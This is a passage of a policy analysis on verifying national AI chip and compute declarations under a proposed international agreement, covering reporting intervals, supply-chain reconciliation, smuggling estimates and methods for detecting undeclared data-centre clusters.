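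Other growth estimates give similar results. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. An older Epoch AI estimate has total capacity growing 3.3× a year since 2022. At these rates, a quarterly report would fall behind by 26% to 35% of the declared figure by the time the next one was due. China's official total grew by an average of 25% a quarter in the year to September 2026.

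The reporting interval matters far more than rounding does. The state in the example adds about 13,000 H100-equivalents a day, while rounding its total to three significant figures changes it by at most 5,000.

Individual sites can grow suddenly. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. If a state had compiled an annual register in early September 2024, it would have listed half the site's actual computing power from February 2025 until the next update that September.

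If an agreement capped capacity, truthfully declared totals would stop rising, and an annual figure would stay roughly accurate. But the annual disclosures in the draft's staged plan come before any cap, when totals go out of date fastest. Two governments that barely trust each other may not agree to detailed disclosures more than once a year, but they could also exchange a simple national total every quarter.

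### The time it takes to train a model

The IAEA bases the timing of its nuclear inspections on how long a state would need to turn the material it has into metal parts for a bomb. Its safeguards glossary calls this the conversion time. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the process.

| Material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
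| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

The time available to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, according to guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA may accept a longer time if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material.

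The International Atomic Energy Agency's "timeliness" goal concerns abrupt diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, all at once. A separate goal covers the total missing over a longer accounting period, so that a state cannot escape notice by taking a little at a time. A state could evade a compute agreement in the same two ways, by hiding a whole cluster or by leaving 500 chips a week off its register.

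For an agreement that limits training, the nearest equivalent to conversion time is the time a cluster needs to complete a forbidden training run. Under the assumptions behind the draft's 16-chip limit, one H100 would take 11,691 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing 11,691 by the number of days between reports gives the largest number of H100s that could not finish such a run in that time.

| Reporting interval | Largest cluster for a 10²⁴ FLOP limit | Largest cluster for a 10²⁶ FLOP limit |
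|---|---|---|
| One year | 32 H100s | 3,200 H100s |
| Six months | 64 H100s | 6,400 H100s |
| 90 days | 130 H100s | 13,000 H100s |
| 14 days | 835 H100s | 83,500 H100s |

By this test, the draft's 90-day updates are frequent enough only for very small clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents passes 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

Reporting hardware more often would not solve this. Even if a state updated its register every hour, the entry for that cluster would be the same before, during and after the run, because hardware reports show only what a state could do. To catch a run in time, other governments need advance notice or continuous monitoring.

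Article IV of the draft requires notice of a run but sets no minimum number of days. That matters little, because the inspectors can take the time they need before they approve a run. It would matter more in the earlier stage of the plan, when the two governments would only notify each other, because one that learned of a run an hour before it began would have no time to ask about it.

A state that plans a forbidden training run will not send a notice, so Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first. Inspectors who came only every few months might still find evidence of a past run in a cluster's records. That risk could deter some states, but by the time inspectors found the evidence, the model would exist and its developer could have copied it.

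Intervals could also vary with cluster size. A university with 30 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so annual updates might be enough, whereas a cluster of 10,000 needs continuous monitoring. The draft requires updates every 90 days for both. One reason to keep the 90-day interval for small clusters is that several owners could combine their clusters between reports.

### Six-monthly updates under New START

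New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, limited long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), it combined inspections with a database of the weapons' numbers, types and locations. Each side updated its data twice a year and notified the other of changes in between.

The forms for these notices are on a U.S. Department of Defense website. To report a change, a government gave the type of weapon, the location, any unique identifiers, the date and the new total. Other forms covered missiles leaving a factory, transfers to a third country and planned launches. Every notice had a sequential number for that year, so the recipient could tell if one was missing.

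Six months between full updates was reasonable under New START because nuclear arsenals changed slowly. In all of 2024, the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). By contrast, a state's computing capacity would grow by 61% in six months at current rates.

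Article V of the draft agreement similarly provides for notices of chip transfers between the 90-day updates. If states sent every notice, the Coalition Technical Body could work out what each register should contain before receiving it. A cluster with 5,000 more chips than expected would then point to an unreported transfer.

An AI chip agreement would have to track many more items than New START, whose form had room for a change of up to 999 items. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Each notice for AI chips would probably have to cover a whole shipment, with the serial numbers in an attached file.

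The New START data exchange broke down three years before the treaty expired. Russia did not provide its data for 1 March 2023, and the United States withheld its own in response. On 1 June the United States also began withholding notifications about individual weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists suspending inspections among the American countermeasures. A shorter reporting interval makes it clear sooner that a state has stopped cooperating, but if the other side responds by withholding its own reports, both have less information.

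### Phasing in the first declaration

An appendix to the draft agreement sets a different schedule for the first register, in which the authorities find and begin monitoring the largest clusters first.

| Clusters with more than | Deadline | Time for the smallest to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
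| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The two schedules conflict over the smallest clusters, which get two years under the appendix and 120 days under Article V, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters because they can reach the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find. They expect authorities to register most of the hardware within days, though registering most of the clusters would take much longer.

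For the smallest clusters in each group, the deadlines are close to the training times, much as the IAEA's detection times are meant to match its conversion times. Larger clusters could finish sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100s, which the authorities would not have to register until day 10, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 31 hours and complete seven such runs by the deadline.

Phasing also leaves time to hide chips. The owner of 900 H100s might have more than three months to move them before anyone had to start monitoring the site. To reduce this risk, the draft would have owners report all covered clusters to their own governments on day 1. Inspectors would also go to the major data centres that day to stop anyone from removing chips, and aircraft would watch for suspicious activity. These measures would be less effective at smaller sites, or against a government that was helping to hide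 the chips.

Even a one-day deadline would come too late if a state had started hiding chips during the negotiations. The parties could require the first declaration to list the chips each state had on an earlier date, such as the day negotiations were announced. States would then have to account for any chips that had since disappeared, although they could still lie about how many they had on that date.

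### A common date and late corrections

Every state should count its chips on the same date. If two states have equal computing capacity that grows 2.6× a year, the one that counts three months later will declare a total 27% higher. Different dates also cause errors when chips move between countries. If state A counts on 31 December and state B on 31 March, both will count 200,000 chips that move from A to B in February, and neither will count them if they move from B to A instead.

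START I required updates every six months, each accurate as of the end of the period and delivered within 30 days, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. A compute agreement could use a similar rule. It could also make the sending state responsible for chips in transit on the date of the count until the receiving state confirmed delivery.

A common date would also make serial numbers more useful for detecting chips counted at two sites. The IAEA's glossary lists a similar trick, in which a state borrows nuclear material from another facility to replace missing material during an inspection.

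If states know the date in advance, however, they can move chips abroad a week before and bring them back afterwards. The technical body could sometimes ask for figures for a date that has already passed. Large companies could probably supply them from their inventory records, but small owners might struggle.

Some declarations will contain honest mistakes. Suppose a government declares 5 million H100-equivalents and learns two months later that a company forgot to report 100,000. If the treaty treats every error as a violation, the government has a reason not to correct it. But if corrections never carry a penalty, a government can leave chips out on purpose and add them only when inspectors are about to find them. One compromise would be to accept corrections without penalty until inspectors announce a visit to the site or another state asks about it.

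The New START forms had spaces for references to earlier notices and for remarks, and a government that received an unclear notice could ask for clarification. Under the same arrangement, a state correcting a compute declaration would identify the original report and explain the change. It would also have to correct any later totals that repeated the error.

### Chips not yet installed

Companies buy many chips months before they can use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips took one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they took two.

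The delay varies between companies and over time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. Chipmakers may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, for example when they sell to a server manufacturer.

A declaration that covers only installed chips could therefore miss a large reserve. If a state declares 5 million installed H100-equivalents but has another million in warehouses, it could have 6 million running a few months later without buying any more. A cap on capacity should count both installed and stored chips, and states could declare them on separate lines, much like those on the plutonium forms.

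The draft agreement already covers much of this. A warehouse with more than 16 H100s would apparently count as a cluster and have to be registered. Article VI would also require the technical body to monitor new chips from the factory until their owners install them in declared clusters.

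## Checking a declared total against chip production and sales

Every chip in a state's total came out of a factory, and most chips crossed a border on the way to their owners. Other governments can use the records of these steps to estimate how many chips the state ought to have:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

"Production" means chips finished in the country during the year, and "retirements" means chips that failed or that their owners scrapped. Reconciliation means comparing this expected stock with the declared total. If the expected stock is 5.3 million H100-equivalents and the state declares 5.25 million, errors in the records probably explain the difference. If it declares 3 million, either it has left chips out or the records are badly wrong.

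Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for plutonium and uranium, and the IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study of verification, gave the first account of how the method could work for chips in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Chips should be easier in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, and the difference would be zero if the records were complete and truthful. Plutonium passes through a reprocessing plant as a liquid and some of it stays in the pipes, so even an honest operator's books never balance exactly.

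The first account has to start from zero and add up all the chips the state has ever acquired. Suppose instead that the other governments accept the state's first declaration as the opening stock. If the state hid 400,000 chips before making that declaration, the account will still balance every year, and the hidden chips will never show up.

Checking a declared total against past production and sales is less work than it sounds, because most computing power is in recent chips. If capacity grows 2.6× a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all the computing power ever delivered (1 ÷ 2.6³). Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales begin in 2022 for a similar reason. Older chips are hard to trace, but they hold little computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the export controls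 of October 2022, equivalent to only 62,000 H100s.

### Who has the records

A few companies dominate each early step in making an AI chip, and each keeps records for its own business.

| Step | Main companies | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Which factories have the machines, and how many |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Wafers processed for each customer, and the share of good chips |
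| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped to each customer |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and contractors | Finished chips that passed their tests |
| Chip sales | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Buyers, quantities and serial numbers |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro and others | Which chips went into which server, and the delivery address |
| Border crossings | Customs offices | Value, weight and declared destination |
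| Operation | Cloud companies | Inventories, repairs and disposals |

ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. They would first monitor the production of memory and logic chips, along with the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication.

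Inspectors can also compare records from different steps of production. An H100 uses five stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped 5.5 million stacks for H100s and Nvidia reported a million finished chips, the leftover memory would be enough for another 100,000. Some of it might be in a warehouse or have failed in testing, but inspectors would know to ask about it. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the logic wafers, packaging and memory that the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

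Without access to company records, outsiders mostly estimate chip sales from financial data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among its chip models and then divides each share by an estimated price. The results can be compared with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, so its total chip count was only 2% too low. But because a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, its total for computing power was about 7% too low.

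The companies with the best records are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their records would help the United States check China's imports, but China would have to check the American total against records from American companies and their partners. China would probably insist that inspectors have direct access to the factories, as Article VI of the draft agreement provides. Taiwan is a complication because many states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

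### A worked account

Suppose analysts draw up the following account for an invented state. They are 90% confident that each true figure is within the error shown.

| Line | H100-equivalents | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | ±100,000 |
| + Production | 500,000 | ±100,000 |
| + Imports | 3,000,000 | ±150,000 |
| − Exports | 100,000 | ±10,000 |
| − Retirements | 100,000 | ±50,000 |
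| Expected stock | 5,300,000 | ±212,000 |

If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so the combined error is smaller than their sum. The analysts square each error, add the squares and take the square root:

√(100,000² + 100,000² + 150,000² + 10,000² + 50,000²) ≈ 212,000

The state declares 5 million. The gap of 300,000 is larger than the error, so the other governments have good reason to ask about it. If they asked whenever the gap exceeded 212,000, they would wrongly suspect an honest state about one year in 20.

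They would also miss a good deal of cheating. A state that hid 212,000 H100-equivalents would have an even chance of escaping notice, since the errors could just as easily shrink the gap as widen it. The other governments could be 95% sure of noticing only if the state hid twice as much, or about 425,000. The table shows how these amounts change with the quality of the records. The figures for training runs are based on 40% utilisation for 90 days.

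| Records | Combined error | Hidden amount they would notice 95% of the time | Training run it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line within 1% | ±36,000 | 73,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The account above | ±212,000 | 425,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The same, with smuggled imports uncertain by ±400,000 | ±453,000 | 906,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Even the best of these accounts would do little to help enforce a limit on training runs. About 32,500 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and 325 could perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft agreement forbids. The method works much better for a cap on total capacity, because hiding 425,000 H100-equivalents would add only 8% to this state's stock.

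The errors may not be independent, either. If the analysts overestimated a chip's price in several lines, those lines will all be too low. In the worst case the errors add up to 410,000 instead of 212,000.

### Testing China's published total

ChinaTalk's estimate allows a rough trial reconciliation for a real country. It covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
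|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips in China | 1,816,000 | |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| All compute available to China | about 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

China's official total for the same date is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, if the reported speeds are for dense computation. That is about 200,000 less than the territorial estimate, and the uncertainty about smuggling alone is several times larger than this gap. The comparison therefore gives no reason to call the official total false, but it would probably have missed an understatement of half a million. ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that have burned out.

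The official total is uncertain. The ministry's figure for the end of June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, but the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million petaflops (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The difference equals the computing power of more than 200,000 H100s. A treaty would have to specify which office's figure counted.

Nobody can make even this limited check for the United States, because the US government publishes no national figure. *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026) attributes this to private ownership of most of the hardware.

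### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most uncertain part of China's total because the people who know how many chips were smuggled are hiding it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how much each sells, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

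Most of that range comes from Epoch AI's guess about the share of diverted chips that investigators have found, which it puts between 10% and 80%, most likely about 25%. The evidence does not show where in that span the true share lies, and lowering it from 80% to 10% makes the total eight times larger.

Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on that work, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the overlap between the three ranges is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The estimates are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware.

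An agreement would change the incentives to smuggle chips. Chinese companies smuggle them because American rules stop them from buying legally. IFP estimates that a newer American rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, mostly H200s. If those sales went ahead, Nvidia's invoices would cover a larger share of China's stock, and the account of that stock would become more accurate.

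### Domestic production

China's own chip production is also hard to estimate. Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000, by the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, without logic chips from TSMC or foreign memory. Because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed, You and colleagues mostly trust it, and they put the year's output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range is much narrower than the disagreement among the analysts they rely on.

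Estimates for 2026 differ almost as much. IFP calculates that a million exported chips would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies Chinese production of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of You and colleagues' estimate for Huawei alone in 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts Chinese output at 1–4% of American output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026.

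Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If Chinese production stays this small, even a large percentage error in estimating it will have little effect on the balance between China and the United States. Huawei's founder is more optimistic. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028. If they succeed, foreign suppliers' records will cover a shrinking share of China's stock, and other governments will need inspectors in Chinese factories.

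### Chips that companies keep, and chips that fail

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so the chips often aren't sold to customers and have no market price. For Google's TPUs, You and colleagues start from what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the chips and orders them from TSMC, then estimate the chips' price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026 they revised their assumptions about which TPU models Google had bought and when. This raised their estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, but their estimate of the chips' computing power by 36%.

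Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range is 1.4 million wide, which is about equal to all the chips ChinaTalk thinks China has bought legally or made. Amazon's main chip, Trainium2, is similarly uncertain at 2 to 3 million units, each about two-thirds as fast as an H100. The American government could get exact figures by asking the companies, but a Chinese analyst checking an American declaration would need Broadcom's or TSMC's records.

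Failed chips matter less at the moment. You et al. suggest a typical life of three to six years and do not subtract retired chips. This makes little difference while older chips are a small share of the total.

A cap would make retirements far more important. If a state keeps a steady total of 5 million H100-equivalents and its chips last five years, it replaces about a million H100-equivalents a year. By falsely reporting a tenth of those as scrapped, it could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. The draft agreement's rule on certified destruction would guard against this.

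### How far independent estimates disagree

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 14%.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally from the leading designers, to the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Customs records and domestic production since 2022 | About 10% |
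| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Advanced AI clusters in 2025 | 14% |
| ChinaTalk | All chips in China, plus those rented abroad | About 14% |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips to count. The lowest estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere puts at about 3% of the world's stock. Including them would raise that estimate to more than 8%, close to the one based on customs records. ChinaTalk's figure would fall from 14% to 9% without the chips rented abroad. The Carnegie paper's 14% is based on data about clusters, so it depends on how many clusters researchers have found in each country. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

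Estimates for the United States differ less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its share of clusters at about 75%, and Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is 72%.

In a companion article, ChinaTalk also estimated China's total from demand. It estimated that Chinese companies need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train their models and serve their users. It then assumed that the whole fleet runs at 20% utilisation and divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million, the same as the supply estimate. The match gives only limited support to the supply estimate because it depends on the assumed utilisation. At 30% utilisation the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

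Forecasts differ even more. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects that by 2030 the computing power installed in the United States could be 3 to 17 times the total available to Chinese firms. The ratio depends on American export controls and how well China's chip industry does.

### When importers and exporters disagree

Two countries should report the same figure for the trade between them, so a mismatch can show that one side has missed something. The OPCW can make this comparison under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the two sides' figures often differ even when nobody is cheating, partly because the common definitions of import and export are voluntary. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January is exported in one year and imported in the next, and goods sent through a third country may appear under the wrong trading partner.

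AI hardware has the same problem, with more money involved. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s at $35,000 each, a typical price including the server. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling. That would make sense, because a smuggler has to deceive the Malaysian and American authorities but breaks no Chinese law by selling the chips in China.

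Customs records alone can't confirm a declared total, because they give the value of a shipment of servers but not the number or type of AI chips inside. An agreement could ask for chip models and serial numbers on each export declaration, and have the importing state confirm them on arrival.

### Following individual chips

Serial numbers allow a much sharper test than adding up totals. Suppose suppliers' records list a million chips delivered to a state, and the state has moved 30,000 of them to a hidden site. Inspectors choose 100 serial numbers at random from the suppliers' list and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is:

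1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With 500 serial numbers, the inspectors would have the same chance of detecting as few as 6,000 missing chips. They must choose the serial numbers from the suppliers' list. Hidden chips are not on the state's own register, so inspectors who choose from it will find every chip they ask for.

The method has limits. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as an unrecorded repair, so inspectors would need to follow up each case. They would also have to see the chips quickly, before the state could bring them back from a hidden site or copy their labels onto other chips. For chips made in the state's own factories, inspectors would have no outside list to choose from unless they were there when the chips were made.

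Such a comparison can reveal gaps like the one at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but this is unproven. Rhodium Group reports that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

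Searches of purchasing records find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over seven months.

Visiting sites is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check chips remotely. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers video inspections, which cost less than visits but which an owner could stage, perhaps with AI-generated footage. Measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message is more promising. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a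 reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip must be within 750 km, so it can't be in China. Satellite navigation would not work as well, because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

Nvidia's chips may need only new firmware (the software built into the chip) to do this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the necessary hardware is already on the chips. Transformer cites research suggesting that the update might cost less than a million dollars. Running the system would presumably cost much more, since somebody has to maintain the servers and investigate chips that fail the test.

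The most thorough assessment, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), concludes that a central system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible way to verify location. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". CSET also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. It recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale, and having a trusted third party run the servers.

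Verifying chip locations would be harder under a treaty than under the American export controls CSET was writing about. The United States can require Nvidia to change its firmware, but it can't require this of Huawei. China might not trust location software from an American company, and neither country would want a foreign server timing replies from its secret military clusters. A state could also leave hidden chips disconnected from the internet. Inspectors would know that those chips had not responded, but would still have to find them.

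## Finding clusters that were left out

Sales records might show that a state has 50,000 more chips than it declared, but they don't show which building the chips are in. Other governments then have to look for the cluster. The difficulty depends mostly on the cluster's size, because a large cluster uses a great deal of electricity and releases nearly all of it as heat.

### Power draw by size

An H100 uses up to 700 watts. The server around it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, and Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the rated power of an eight-chip server as 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment in the building. A whole site typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, mostly because of cooling:

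1.275 kW × 1.14 × 1.3 ≈ 1.9 kW per H100

| H100s | Chips alone | Whole site at full load | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 190 MW | 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 19 MW | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1.9 MW | 1,600 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 190 kW | 160 |

Actual use is somewhat lower, since training jobs seldom draw more than about 80% of a server's rated power.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so a cluster of a given capacity draws less power and is becoming harder to notice. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google data centre in Nebraska had about 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, and its computing equipment could draw 237 MW, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents running on 395 MW by late 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 6 MW,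 including cooling.

### Which methods work at which size

In an appendix to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods would be to foreign governments checking a state's declarations. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very |
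| Whistleblower programmes | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | Very | – | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very | Very | Very |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Some of the ratings for small clusters seem too high. An inspector who enters a data centre will recognise it at once, but someone first has to work out which building to inspect. A cluster of 100 chips also has far fewer staff who might report it than a cluster of 100,000.

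When a government is searching its own territory, the ratings change to very useful for interviews, at least for clusters as small as 100 chips, and only somewhat useful for whistleblowers. This makes sense because the police can question the owner's employees directly, while a foreign government may have to wait for one of them to come forward.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) look for the size at which each detection method stops working. They conclude that other governments could find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Their main evidence is a single test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit,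 and intelligence agencies may have better tools.

The result has a plausible physical explanation, though. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

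Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner trying to hide a cluster could conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Sales data give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest.

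The uncertain range matters because even 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Owners could also pool many small clusters, so finding only the large ones would not be enough.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) is an early survey of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven later proposals. Six of the eight include satellites, six include challenge inspections and five include whistleblower protection. Overall, the proposals focus more on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about than on finding chips they don't know about.

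### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company statements or social media, then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the area for newly cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

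Three features help to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful for estimating capacity. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little other information about a site's power. They count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, and then calculate:

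computing power in MW = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the building corresponds to about 212 MW.

The model is not usually that accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power in megawatts to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Suppose analysts estimate that a site has 100 MW of computing equipment and know that all its chips are H100s. They would calculate that it has about 69,000 chips, but with an error of up to a factor of 1.4, the true number could be anywhere from 49,000 to 96,000.

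The type of chip can matter even more. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI expects in Omaha in 2028, the same 100 MW would support about 229,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from what its owner has been buying, but the analysts might not know who owns a secret site.

Analysts can also mistake one kind of cooling for another. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Buildings of Amazon's standard design have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

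Permits help to correct such mistakes. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. But many countries don't publish these documents, and a government is unlikely to publish one for a cluster it is hiding.

Epoch AI estimates that its database now covers nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. That share doesn't measure how well satellites find hidden sites, because companies had publicly announced many of the data centres and Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest. It may be missing sites below 100 MW, each of which could have up to about 50,000 H100s, according to the table above.

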